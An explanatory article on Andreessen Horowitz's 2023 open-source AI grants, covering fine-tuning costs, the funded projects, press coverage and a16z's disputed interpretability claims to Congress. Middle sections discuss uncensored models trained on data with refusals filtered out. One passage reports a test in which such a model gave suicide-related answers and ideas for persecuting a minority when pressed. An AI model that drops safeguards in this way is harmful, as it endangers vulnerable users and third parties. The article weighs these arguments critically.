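# The a16z Open Source AI Grant Program: Its Launch in August 2023 and What Followed

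## Independent open-source AI developers and Andreessen Horowitz before August 2023

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture capital firm, runs the a16z Open Source AI Grant program, which gives money to independent developers who work on AI models that anyone can download. Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) announced the program and its first eight projects on 30 August 2023 in *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*. Venture capital firms make money by buying shares in young companies, but a16z received no shares in return for these grants. In the half year before the announcement, hobbyists and small teams had modified language models released by Meta, often at their own expense.

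a16z calls such models open source. The usage is loose: anyone can download and modify the model, but its licence may carry restrictions and its maker may keep the training data secret.

### What the developers did with released models

Meta released the first LLaMA models in February 2023. LLaMA is a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that Meta set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware and change it. Outsiders produced modified versions and supporting software within weeks of the weights becoming public, as Wolfe recounts in *The History of Open-Source LLMs*. One of them, Georgi Gerganov, wrote llama.cpp, a library that runs the models on a laptop. The programmer Simon Willison thinks Gerganov's effect on models that people run at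 home is hard to overstate.

LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) lists a custom licence that covers both commercial and research use.

Much of the outsiders' work was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour or skills. Willison describes a demonstration in which Jeremy Howard fine-tunes Llama 2 on an open dataset so that it turns ordinary questions into database queries.

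Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of requests and answers. LLaMA needed it because it was a base model that had only learned to continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with more quiz questions. After instruction tuning, it replies "Paris". Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, called the lack of this step in LLaMA an enormous usability problem. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) describes how, in March 2023, a Stanford group had an OpenAI model write 52,000 instruction-tuning examples and then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them.

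Other developers worked on making the models smaller so that inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, would be cheaper. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits but loses some accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA takes about 14 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 GB at 4 bits, so it can run on an ordinary graphics card instead of a costly one. Joel Kang, whose notes Willison links to, tried to make inference cheaper with Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot, on a rented card that cost $0.615 an hour. At 4 bits the model needed 7.5 GB.

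By early September 2023, Tom Jobbins, who publishes as TheBloke, had been quantizing other people's models for months and giving the results away. His page *LLaMA 7B* offers versions of the smallest LLaMA at 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 bits. *theBloke's Impact* (maddes8cht, 2023) described his collection as the unofficial first place to look for a quantized model and praised how quickly and reliably new fine-tunes appeared there.

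In July 2023, Eric Hartford announced Dolphin, a more ambitious independent project. Microsoft researchers had described Orca, a model that learned from step-by-step explanations written by GPT-4. *Dolphin* explains that Hartford doubted Microsoft would release the data and decided to rebuild it. Hartford and a team of volunteers assembled about 1 million examples with answers from GPT-4 and 3.5 million with answers from GPT-3.5, then filtered out those in which the OpenAI models refused, evaded or moralised. Developers call a model trained on such data uncensored, because it refuses few or no requests. Hartford said users could add their own alignment on top.

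Volunteers could produce the data with patience and an OpenAI account, but Hartford also planned to train Dolphin on six base models of between 7 and 65 billion parameters, which required hardware. Hartford thanked a chatbot company, chirper.ai, for sponsorship, and a model card on Hugging Face, the site where most of these developers publish, lists two individuals as financial sponsors. That summer Hartford also publicly asked for sponsors of computing time.

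### What computing cost

a16z followed this field as an investor. Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023), in *Emerging Architectures for LLM Applications*, mapped the software that startups were building around language models, and a separate a16z analysis, with cloud prices as of 7 April 2023, dealt with the cost of the chips. These are graphics processors, or GPUs, and the standard one for training was Nvidia's A100. According to a16z, many companies were spending more than 80% of all the capital they had raised on computing. It also put demand at ten times supply, but on hearsay: the figure came from unnamed "reputable sources". A later a16z interview, *How GPU Access Helps Startups Be Agile*, traces the shortage to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, which left capacity forecasts wrong by a factor of 5 to 10.

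The analysis gives a rule of thumb for how much work training takes. Text goes into a model as tokens, short pieces of about four characters. Producing output costs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training needs that forward pass plus a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and costs another four. The total is about six operations per parameter per token:

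operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Memory use also grows with the number of parameters. With 32-bit numbers, each parameter takes 4 bytes for the weight and, by a16z's count, another 8 bytes for values needed during training.

A developer fine-tuning all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 million tokens, roughly 2 billion characters of text, would need 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^8), or 2.1 × 10^19, operations. An A100 can in theory perform 312 trillion operations a second, but real training is much slower, so this example assumes 40% efficiency. It takes its price from a16z's estimate of $560,000 for training GPT-3, which works out at about $2 per A100-hour.

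| Illustrative run on 500 million tokens | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2.1 × 10^19 | 2.1 × 10^20 |
| A100 time at 40% efficiency | 47 hours | 467 hours |
| Computing cost | about $94 | about $940 |
| Memory with 16-bit numbers | about 56 GB | about 560 GB |

The memory row uses a rough guide from UVA Research Computing's *Selecting a GPU for Fine-Tuning*, which puts the memory needed at four times the size of the model. The larger version of the A100 holds 80 GB, so the small model fits on one chip, but only with the shorter number format. At 32 bits, a16z's rule gives 84 GB, which is slightly too much. a16z's remark that a 12 GB consumer card could "barely" train a 4-billion-parameter model seems optimistic, since such a model would need 48 GB by the same rule. The large model needs at least seven A100s at once, at a time when, according to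 a16z, they had been in short supply for more than a year and large clusters could require a long-term commitment.

Stanford's actual cost was in the same range. The Alpaca run took three hours on eight A100s and cost under $100, and generating the data cost less than $500 more. Many individuals could afford one such run, but developers rarely get the data and settings right the first time, and ten attempts at the 70-billion-parameter size would cost more than $9,000. At these rates, one full run on each of the six base models that Hartford had in mind would cost about $2,500. Dolphin's 4.5 million examples probably amounted to well over 500 million tokens.

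Developers could already get around part of the problem. Hartford, who had started with a single consumer graphics card, wrote in *Fine-tuning Alpaca 30b 4-bit on consumer hardware* that new methods had made it possible to fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model on one. LoRA, the best known of these methods, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) combined this with quantization by freezing the base model at 4 bits. They could fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU, and their best chatbots took 24 hours to train. In *ModuLoRA*'s measurements (2023), fine-tuning the largest LLaMA needed 360.4 GB of memory with ordinary LoRA, 36.7 GB with QLoRA, and 21.8 GB with a 2-bit variant, which is little enough for a good gaming card. Those figures are for short texts processed one at a time,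 and longer texts need more.

a16z's statement in August 2023 that even fine-tuning takes significant GPU resources was true of full fine-tuning but much less true of QLoRA, which had been public since May. Tests in *AQLoRA* (2026) used QLoRA to fit a 7-billion-parameter model into about 10 GB, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, still recommends it for fitting a 30-billion-parameter model on one card. QLoRA mainly saves memory, though. Every token still passes through the whole model, and a developer who wants to try many datasets still has to pay for many runs.

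None of these techniques helps make a base model. Meta used 3.3 million A100-hours to pretrain the Llama 2 family, which would cost $6.6 million at $2 an hour. Independent developers therefore depended on large companies continuing to release weights and on governments continuing to allow it.

### Andreessen's essay of June 2023

a16z's cost analysis left open whether the price of computing would stop newcomers from catching up with rich incumbents, and mentioned Alpaca as a sign that it might not. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, was worried about a different barrier. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of some 7,000 words that a16z published on 6 June, argued that fear of AI was about to produce laws that would protect the biggest AI companies from competition. A "hysterical freakout" in Washington had prompted him to write it, he told a podcast, according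 to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*.

Andreessen's argument borrows an idea from economists who study the prohibition of alcohol in the United States. Two groups wanted prohibition: Baptists, who sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and bootleggers, who made fortunes once legal sellers had gone. Andreessen casts people who warn of catastrophe from AI as the Baptists, though he suspects some of them are paid for their alarm. His bootleggers are heads of AI companies who would earn more if regulation kept out startups and open-source developers. He says the bootleggers usually win, and the result is regulatory capture, which Fortune (2023) explained as wealthy companies designing rules that only they can meet. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were too big to fail.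 He writes that those banks are now much larger.

He therefore proposes that companies large and small build AI as fast as they can, without government protection from competitors. He also writes that "there should be no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever." He argues that even where open-source AI models do not beat commercial ones, students can learn from them and people without money can use them.

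He accepts one objection, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He replies that the knowledge is already public, so only a police state could suppress it. He adds that nearly every harmful use he has heard of is already a crime, and that defenders can use AI too. He is much less sympathetic to limits on what models may say, which he likens to content moderation on social media. In his view, narrow rules against terrible material there always grow into broad censorship. This argument applies directly to projects like Dolphin, although the essay names none of them.

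Andreessen's argument about capture is weaker than he makes it sound. It concerns who profits from rules, and he allows that the Baptists may be right about the danger, so it cannot show that the danger is small. To show that, he relies on a separate claim that AI is not alive and has no goals of its own. His evidence that AI regulation would end in a cartel is the comparison with banking, and he identifies no AI bill that would have this effect. Still, the worry is reasonable for the people described above. A licensing or testing requirement that a large company could leave to its lawyers might well end a project run by four volunteers.

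Andreessen also had money at stake. In his annotations to Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs objected that Andreessen questions everyone's motives except his own, though he grows richer as AI succeeds. TIME, citing The Information, reported that a16z had backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. Such startups benefit from light regulation and from good models they can use for free. This financial interest does not make Andreessen's argument wrong, but he questions his opponents' motives on the same grounds.

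Andreessen ends the essay by promising that he and his firm will back as many AI engineers as they can. The essay does not mention grants. He returned to the subject in a statement to the US Senate that October.

### AI Grant, and how a grant differs from a SAFE

a16z was not the first investor to pay for open-source AI without asking for shares. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and the investor Daniel Gross had started AI Grant in 2017. Product Hunt's *AI Grant* page records the early terms, $2,500 in cash and $20,000 in Google cloud credits, along with some help with labelling data. By mid-2023 the program had two branches. On the page with a startup deadline of 1 July 2023, AI Grant offered open-source projects between $10,000 and $100,000, no strings attached, and time on a GPU cluster called Andromeda. Startups could get $250,000 on a SAFE.

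Another AI Grant page gives a lower range for the grants, $5,000 to $50,000 in cash or computing time. It is the later of the two pages, since it lists a grant for work on GGUF, a file format for quantized models. According to a model page on Hugging Face, llama.cpp's developers introduced GGUF on 21 August 2023. The higher range therefore applied in the months before a16z's launch.

SAFE stands for "simple agreement for future equity". The investor pays now, and the contract turns into shares when the company next sells stock. Suppose a startup takes the $250,000 and later raises money at a valuation of $10 million, counting the new money. The contract then becomes $250,000 worth of shares, or 2.5% of the company. Many SAFEs also set a cap, a maximum valuation for the conversion, which rewards the investor for investing early. With a cap of $5 million, the same payment would buy 5%. AI Grant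 asked for neither a cap nor a discount, but it kept the right to any better terms the startup later gave another SAFE investor.

Friedman and Gross said on their site that the startup money was an investment, not a grant, and they required each startup to become a Delaware corporation before they paid. Someone like Jobbins, who converted models and gave them away, had no stock to sell and perhaps no wish to found a company. A SAFE is of no use to such a person, and accepting one would mean promising to build something that investors will later want to buy into, which a grant does not require.

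The funder may still benefit. AI Grant's early recipients later founded companies including Cohere, a developer of language models, and Friedman and Gross separately invested $1 million to $100 million at a time in startups. Whether a16z had similar benefits in mind can only be inferred. Its August announcement described the money as "not an investment or SAFE note".

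## The announcement of 30 August 2023: reasons, terms and recipients

Bornstein and Rajko Radovanovic wrote the announcement, which is only about 250 words long excluding its list of recipients. They devote most of it to their reasons and state the terms in a single sentence. Radovanovic is an investing partner on a16z's infrastructure team who "incubated and helps run" the program, according to his a16z profile.

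### The reasons

Bornstein and Radovanovic begin by saying they believe AI "has the power to save the world". They do not defend this claim, presumably because Andreessen had done so in June, in an essay with almost the same words in its title. Such a large claim is hardly necessary to justify the program, since a funder who merely thought AI was useful could give the same grants.

The announcement also calls a thriving open-source ecosystem "essential to building this future", but the rest of the text supports only the weaker claim that open-source work is useful. To support the stronger claim, a16z would have to show that AI could not deliver its benefits if a few companies kept the weights to themselves. Millions of people were already using ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI kept private.

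Two arguments could narrow the gap. One, in the spirit of Andreessen's essay, is that free models maintain competition with the large AI companies. The other is that outsiders can examine an open model. In 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, Abeba Birhane, who studies bias in AI datasets, says that the open datasets and models are bad too, but "at least, we have access". Both are good reasons to want open models, but neither shows that the future a16z hopes for depends on them. Open models might even hinder part of that future. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, which summarises his essay, Andreessen also wants Western AI to dominate globally, but a Chinese developer can download open weights as easily as anyone else.

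The announcement next claims that some open models now "rival closed-source alternatives". Jon Durbin, a developer whose work a16z sponsored, writes on the Hugging Face page for *airoboros 3b 3p0* that the output of small open models falls far short of GPT-4's and even GPT-3.5's. He had a reason to play them down, because OpenAI forbids customers to train competing models on its output. Durbin had trained his models mostly on GPT-4's output and was arguing that they did not compete. Hartford also used output from OpenAI's models to train Dolphin. Both developers therefore relied partly on closed models to build an alternative to them, and OpenAI could in principle have cut off their access.

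Bornstein and Radovanovic then credit "hundreds of small teams and individuals" with making the models more useful, accessible and fast. They give no source for the number, though it is plausible. They also credit such projects with improving understanding of the technology, and include research on language model security among their examples. None of the first eight projects was security research. Most made models easier to run or better at following instructions, so the claim about usefulness fits this batch better than the claim about understanding.

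The best-supported step in the announcement's argument is the claim that the people behind the projects often lack the resources to finish or maintain them. A homage to the webcomic xkcd appears beside this claim, presumably to its well-known drawing of the world's digital infrastructure resting on a piece that one unthanked person maintains. Jobbins fits the description. Writing as TheBloke in *Mistral-7B-v0.1-GGUF*, he thanks a16z twice for its grant and asks readers for donations in between. The developer known as oobabooga writes in text-generation-webui's *Acknowledge a16z support* that the grant "will allow me to dedicate more time" to the project. The claim fits vLLM, a software library from the University of California, Berkeley, less well. The paper that introduced it, *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), acknowledges gifts from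 a16z and eleven other donors, including Google, Microsoft and IBM.

Finally, Bornstein and Radovanovic argue that the shortage is worse in AI than in traditional infrastructure software, because even fine-tuning needs a lot of GPU time. The comparison is fair for people who train models, despite the cheaper methods available by then, since someone who maintains an ordinary web library can test it on a laptop. But only four of the eight projects consisted of fine-tuning models. A web interface mostly takes its author's time, so the older argument about unpaid maintainers fits that kind of work better.

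### The eight projects

Issue 339 of Jack Clark's AI newsletter, *Import AI*, reproduces a16z's descriptions of the eight projects. Recipients' acknowledgements and 404 Media's reporting identify most of the projects by name.

| Project | What users get | Recipient, where identified |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning on synthetic data | Models that follow requests | Jon Durbin (inferred) |
| Fine-tuning uncensored models | Models that refuse few requests | Eric Hartford |
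| Fine-tuning for particular industries | Models suited to one trade's vocabulary and documents | – |
| Quantizing models to run locally | Smaller files that fit on a home computer | Tom Jobbins (TheBloke) |
| Web interface for local models | A chat window in place of typed commands | oobabooga |
| Synthetic data pipeline | Training examples for other developers | Teknium (inferred) |
| High-throughput inference library | Cheaper service to many people at once | Woosuk Kwon and Zhuohan Li (vLLM) |
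| New fine-tuned models | A wider choice of ready-made models | – |

The two inferred names are based on acknowledgments that thank a16z but do not mention the program. Durbin thanks the firm for sponsoring the cost of "building models and associated tools". The developer Teknium, on the *OpenHermes-7B* page on Hugging Face, thanks it for "sponsoring my work". Both were working on synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model instead of a person. Durbin also wrote the tool that generates his examples, so his name and Teknium's might need to be swapped.

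The European Open Source AI Index's *Airoboros* entry describes the tool as a version of Self-Instruct, a method in which a language model writes both the instructions and the answers. A developer can use it to teach a model specific habits. Durbin, for instance, trained his models to answer from a supplied text even where it contradicts what they had learned. If a passage states that blueberries are now green and a user asks what colour they are, the model answers green and cites the passage. A business that wants answers from its own documents needs this behaviour. Durbin's examples also cover turning a request into a structured command that another program can carry out.

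A synthetic data pipeline mainly helps people who train models, and ordinary users benefit only later. Teknium trained OpenHermes on 242,000 examples, including Durbin's data, after removing refusals and disclaimers. GPT-4 wrote most of the examples.

The benefit to users is clearest in Jobbins's work. He offers Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, as twelve quantized files of 3.08 to 7.70 GB, while the 16-bit original takes more than 14 GB. He recommends a 4-bit version of 4.37 GB, which needs up to 6.87 GB of memory and so runs on many laptops without a graphics card. He warns of "significant quality loss" in the smallest file.

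The savings are slightly smaller than the number of bits suggests. In the main 4-bit format, the software divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores each weight as one of 16 levels. It also stores a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum for each block, and some further values for each group of eight blocks, to turn the levels back into usable numbers. This brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight.

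To open the file, the user needs a program such as oobabooga's text-generation-webui, which runs on the user's own computer and appears as a page in the browser. The user pastes in the name of one of Jobbins's files, clicks "Download" and can then chat with the model. Jobbins calls text-generation-webui the most widely used interface of its kind. 404 Media's reporter used it to try out a model by Hartford, another grant recipient.

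vLLM is for those who serve a model to many people at once. While a model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results for every token so far, because recomputing them at each step would be very slow. These results take up a lot of GPU memory, and nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. Suppose a server sets aside one unbroken stretch of memory for 2,048 tokens per request, and a typical request uses 512. Three-quarters of the reserved memory then lies idle. vLLM borrows a solution from operating systems. It cuts the memory into small blocks, hands them out as the answer grows and keeps a table of where each one is. With blocks of 16 tokens, a request never wastes more than 15 tokens' worth of space.

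A server can therefore handle more requests on the same chip. In the developers' tests, vLLM processed two to four times as much as the best earlier systems. Kwon and Li (2023) reported in *First Meetup @ SF*, their slides for a users' meeting that October, that a new version was up to 66% faster than an earlier one. Nothing links that gain to a16z's money. Companies and researchers with many users benefit most from vLLM, while someone chatting with one model at home would notice little difference.

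### The terms

In the August announcement, Bornstein and Radovanovic promise grant funding, "not an investment or SAFE note", so that developers can continue working "without the pressure to generate financial returns". *Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) and *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) repeat that the money is not an investment. The August announcement does not mention reporting duties, licences for the finished work, publicity, or what happens if a recipient later starts a company.

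Hartford gave 404 Media a more detailed account. He said that a16z "paid for the required compute to complete the project", meaning Dolphin, and had no control over it. The one stipulation he named was that a16z could decide whether he should thank the firm in the release announcement and on the model's page. He also said that a16z planned a dinner where recipients could meet, "in hopes that some startup ideas may spark", and that its influence went no further.

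The stipulation is unusual because funders often require credit, whereas a16z apparently kept the right to decide whether it would be credited. If other grants carried the same condition, a project that does not acknowledge a16z may still have received its money. a16z was not hiding its support for Hartford, since it had announced the grant itself. It may have wanted to see the model before its name appeared on it.

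Other recipients wrote less about terms. oobabooga thanked a16z for a "generous grant", given in August 2023, to support "my independent work on this project". The grant was probably at least partly cash, since it freed up time for that work. Jobbins wrote only that a grant supported his work on language models. Teknium credited someone else with providing the computing for OpenHermes, so a16z's sponsorship must have covered something other than that training run.

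The vLLM grant is the best documented. In its project news for August 2023, vLLM thanks a16z for a grant to support "open-source development and research". The October meeting took place at a16z's San Francisco office, and Kwon and Li thanked the sponsor for the venue and an "open-source AI grant". Bornstein, Cui and Raghuram (2026) confirm in *Investing in Inferact* that the program's first grant went to the vLLM team. It is unclear from these sources whether the team received money or computing time. vLLM's *Sponsors* page lists a16z under cash donations but doesn't date the donation or link it to the grant program, so it may have been separate from the grant.

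a16z's announcement does not use the phrase "no strings attached", which is common for grants like these and which AI Grant used for its own. The phrase is nearly accurate for Hartford, who did not have to give up shares, repay the money or give a16z any say over the model. He only had to decide about a line of thanks. For the other recipients it is plausible but unproven, because thank-you notes rarely list a grant's conditions. The closest any of them comes to describing the terms is oobabooga's word "independent".

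The dinner was not a condition of the grant, but it makes the grant look less like a gift with nothing expected in return. Venture capital firms try to find promising founders before their competitors do, and a dinner with admired open-source developers is a good place to look. a16z could free recipients from any pressure to earn money and still hope that some of them would start companies. It later invested in a company founded by vLLM's maintainers. That does not show that the grant was a disguised first payment, since no one has reported that the team promised a16z anything.

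### How a16z chose the recipients

In the announcement, Bornstein and Radovanovic give no selection criteria, application process, grant sizes or total budget, and describe the intended recipients only as "a small group of open source developers". AI Grant, by contrast, published a range of amounts and a link for applications. 404 Media asked a16z for comment and received no immediate reply.

What a16z favoured can only be inferred from eight projects, four of which have no confirmed recipient. Most of the identified recipients had already proved themselves. vLLM had been serving the Vicuna chatbot since April, Jobbins had been publishing quantized models for months, and text-generation-webui had many users. a16z seems to have been rewarding finished or half-finished work more than judging proposals, and it would have had less need of an application form if it already knew the recipients'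 work.

All eight projects concerned language models, and none aimed to build a new base model, which would have cost far more than a small grant could cover. a16z may have wanted projects that worked together. For example, a user could shrink a fine-tuned model with Jobbins's methods and run it in oobabooga's interface, while a company could serve the same model with vLLM. But developers in this small field used each other's work anyway, so a16z might have chosen the same projects just by picking the best-known names.

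The inclusion of an uncensored model suggests that a16z did not count a lack of refusals against a project. In fact, the announcement lists "removing censorship from LLM outputs" as an example of work that advances the field. The announcement does not mention a safety review, and neither did Hartford, who described a16z's one stipulation in some detail.

a16z's later descriptions of the program come closer to criteria. In December 2023 Bornstein and Radovanovic wrote that it supports developers and small teams who build "critical pieces of the open source AI stack". By June 2025 the wording was "important work to support AI development outside of the major labs". vLLM fits the first description easily. It is harder to see how a16z would use either to choose between two fine-tuned models.

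## Press coverage and the argument over uncensored models, autumn 2023

Three early reports on the grants differ mainly in how much they discuss the uncensored models. The Decoder's *Open source AI projects get a much-needed boost with new grant program* is a single paragraph that accepts a16z's account, including the claim that open models rival closed ones. It lists uncensored fine-tuning among the projects without comment, and its only judgment is the word "much-needed" in the headline.

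In the 5 September issue of *Import AI*, Clark treated the grants as a move in a "culture war" within AI. He described two camps that both hope to make AI safe, one through central control and the other by spreading models and tools as widely as possible. He put a16z in the second camp and predicted that the firm would use the grants to present itself as a friend of the "little guy" in arguments over who should control AI. Clark has a stake in these debates as a co-founder of Anthropic, which he listed with OpenAI and Google as a maker of proprietary systems. His description still seems fair, although a16z's August announcement did not argue that open models are safer. The firm made that argument in Washington later that autumn.

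In the first week of September, the technology news site 404 Media led with the uncensored models, under a headline about a16z funding an AI that would give users advice on suicide. The site praised the open-source messaging app Signal and the open-source operating system Linux, and complained that the big internet platforms run on algorithms that outsiders can't check. But it compared uncensored models to downloadable blueprints for 3D-printed guns, and admitted that "we pretty much have no idea" what will happen once anyone can use them.

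### 404 Media's test

404 Media's reporter put a few harmful questions to ChatGPT and to two of Hartford's models, dolphin-llama2-7b and WizardLM-7B-Uncensored. Dolphin is the project a16z funded. WizardLM-7B-Uncensored is based on Meta's first LLaMA, and the article does not say that a16z funded it. The reporter ran Hartford's models locally in oobabooga's interface, so the test used two of the eight funded projects, Dolphin and the interface.

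| Subject of the question | ChatGPT | Dolphin | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Declined | Gave a warning and a hotline number, then answered when the reporter insisted | No result reported |
| Persecution of a minority | Declined | Objected, then offered some ideas when pressed | Answered, but about a different group |
| A racist premise | Declined | Rejected the premise | Called it controversial, then partly accepted it |

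These few answers prove that Hartford's models can say things that ChatGPT withheld, but they are far too few to show how often this happens. ChatGPT declined all three questions, which is weak evidence that it consistently declines such questions. A model that answered 63% of them would still decline three in a row about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). That calculation also treats the questions as a random sample, whereas the reporter chose them. The article reports no repeated trials, and the same question may get a different answer on a second attempt because language models usually pick their words partly at random.

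Another weakness of the comparison with ChatGPT is that OpenAI can put filters and warnings around the model, while the reporter used Dolphin without any. A better comparison would have been the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, running on the same computer. That would have isolated the effect of Hartford's tuning. A comparison with a search engine would have shown whether Dolphin gave the user anything a search would not. 404 Media reports neither comparison, so its test did not measure added harm.

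Dolphin offered a hotline number and objected to a hateful request, which is perhaps the most surprising result because Hartford had filtered out training examples in which OpenAI's models refused or moralised. The filter may have missed some examples, or the model may have learned these responses from the ordinary text that Meta trained it on. In either case, "uncensored" describes Hartford's data preparation more accurately than the model's behaviour.

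### Hartford's defence and the objections to it

Hartford told 404 Media that "the information is already in the base model" and that he only separates alignment from instruction tuning. By alignment he means training a model to respect certain values, including by refusing some requests. A typical set of training examples teaches a model both how to answer and when to refuse. Hartford wants to teach only how to answer and let someone else add the refusals.

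He is probably right about the information. A base model is trained on vastly more text than any fine-tuning dataset contains. OpenAI's models generated Dolphin's examples, and because those models refuse many harmful requests, the examples are unlikely to have added much dangerous information. But instruction tuning makes the information already in the base model much easier to get. For someone in crisis, a refusal and a helpline number may also matter, even if the same information is easy to find online.

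Hartford next argues from ownership. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he wrote in May 2023, comparing a model to his toaster, his car and his knife. This is persuasive for a novelist whose chatbot won't help with a murder scene, but less so when the user's request concerns other people. Hartford asked GPT-4 to rebut his case and published the result in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. GPT-4 objected that an AI, unlike a toaster, can have far-reaching effects on society, and that extremist groups would get their models too. Hartford found some validity on both sides but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

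Hartford also had GPT-4 write a reply in his favour, on the grounds that the police should deal with misuse and that society lets people drive, with rules, although cars can do harm. The comparison with cars only partly supports him, because governments punish dangerous drivers but also require manufacturers to fit brakes and seat belts. A person could accept the comparison and still want developers to build in some refusals.

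His third argument is that whoever runs the service should choose its values. Catholic community services and Planned Parenthood could then each have an AI that suits them, without OpenAI deciding for both. The idea that one company should not set everyone's values has support outside the uncensored scene. In the same issue of *Import AI*, Clark summarises a paper from a workshop at Google on the security risks of generative AI, which recommends exploring "pluralistic value alignment". Hartford's version works well where a responsible organisation stands between the model and the public. 404 Media's test had no such organisation, because the reporter was both the user and the provider, as is anyone who runs Dolphin at home.

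Removing refusals also does not produce a neutral model that each group can then adjust. Two models by the same developer gave conflicting answers about a racist premise, presumably because they were trained on different text. A provider that adds no values of its own still passes on those the model learned in training.

The most serious objection is that Hartford can't restore refusals in weights people have already downloaded. If researchers discovered, a month after a release, that a model gave real help with a serious crime, Hartford could publish a corrected model and delete the old one, but existing copies would still work as before, whereas OpenAI could change ChatGPT for all its users. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and found the Dolphin family in 30% of the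 1,643 applications it identified as using such models. Other people had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, and those copies remain available if the original disappears.

Hartford could reply that Meta made the irreversible decision when it released the weights. Anyone with about a hundred dollars could then fine-tune a small model to refuse less, and many people did. Hartford was already defending uncensored models in May 2023, months before the grant. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) later identified 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, though its definition also includes some base models. So a16z did not start the practice, and withholding one grant would probably not have stopped it. But the reply has a limit, because the developer who tunes a model can hold the company that released it responsible, and the person who quantizes it can hold the developer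 responsible. a16z was paying for several of these steps at once, including the interface that let beginners use the result.

How much this mattered in 2023 depends on what the models could do. A 7-billion-parameter chatbot that often gets its facts wrong is little help to someone trying to do harm, so the benefits to writers, researchers and tinkerers could plausibly outweigh the added risk. The objection becomes stronger as open models improve, because the mistakes that nobody can undo become more harmful. There is also some evidence of misuse now. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications it found as explicitly malicious, though this doesn't measure added harm, since their makers might have managed with another model.

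404 Media reported Abeba Birhane's point about access alongside Hartford's case, but her point supports a different conclusion from his. She was comparing LAION-5B, an open dataset of images and captions, with OpenAI's closed systems, which she thought "likely to be worse". Allowing researchers to inspect them is a good reason to publish datasets and weights, but little reason to remove refusals, because researchers can examine a model that refuses as easily as one that does not, and may want to study how the refusals work.

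### The statement to the Senate

On 24 October 2023, Andreessen submitted a written statement to an AI Insight Forum, one of a series of meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer held to inform lawmakers about AI. He asked for open-source development to stay unregulated, as he had in his June essay. He also said that the industry had solved the "black box" problem, the inability to explain why an AI model reached its conclusions. Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, made the same claim at another forum on 6 December, writing in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

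The sequence fits Clark's prediction. In August a16z gave money to independent developers, and in October its co-founder asked senators not to regulate work like theirs. This doesn't show that a16z designed the grants as lobbying, since Casado's statement does not mention the grants, and a firm that believed in open models, or expected to profit from them, might well have done both separately.

Casado's argument that open models are safer relies heavily on the black-box claim. He compares open source to peer review, with thousands or even millions of people searching each line for flaws. This is reasonable for ordinary software, where a skilled reader can often spot a mistake in the code, though it can exaggerate how many people actually look. A language model's code is short and does little more than multiply and add. The model's response to a particular question depends on billions of weights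 that no person wrote. Anyone who downloads Dolphin can see every weight and still have no idea which ones lead it to offer a hotline number. If researchers had really solved this problem, the comparison with peer review would apply to AI models too. Without a solution, outsiders can test an open model and experiment with its insides, which is valuable, but they can't read it for flaws as they would read a program.

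Researchers had not solved the problem of understanding how AI models work internally. a16z claimed otherwise, in almost the same wording, in a letter to President Biden and in evidence to the UK Parliament. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, replied that the statement was false and "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". His reply appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both men want to halt the development of superhuman AI, so they are not neutral about a16z. But Casado later admitted, when pressed, that the claim was untrue, and the programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to Biden, called it "clearly incorrect" and said that he had not proofread it. Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no attempt by a16z or the signatories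 to correct the record with either government.

The same page describes how far interpretability research had come by December 2024. At the time, many language models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers at a laboratory called Transluce had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each neuron in a small Llama model, and had trained another model to summarise these records in English. They then asked the Llama model the question and checked which neurons were active. Some of the most active were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

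Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that fixing a comparable fault in a five-line program would have been trivial. The demonstration also supports part of a16z's case, since the researchers could carry it out only because Meta had released the model's weights. Open models help people work on the black-box problem, which is a better argument for them than the claim that the problem no longer exists.

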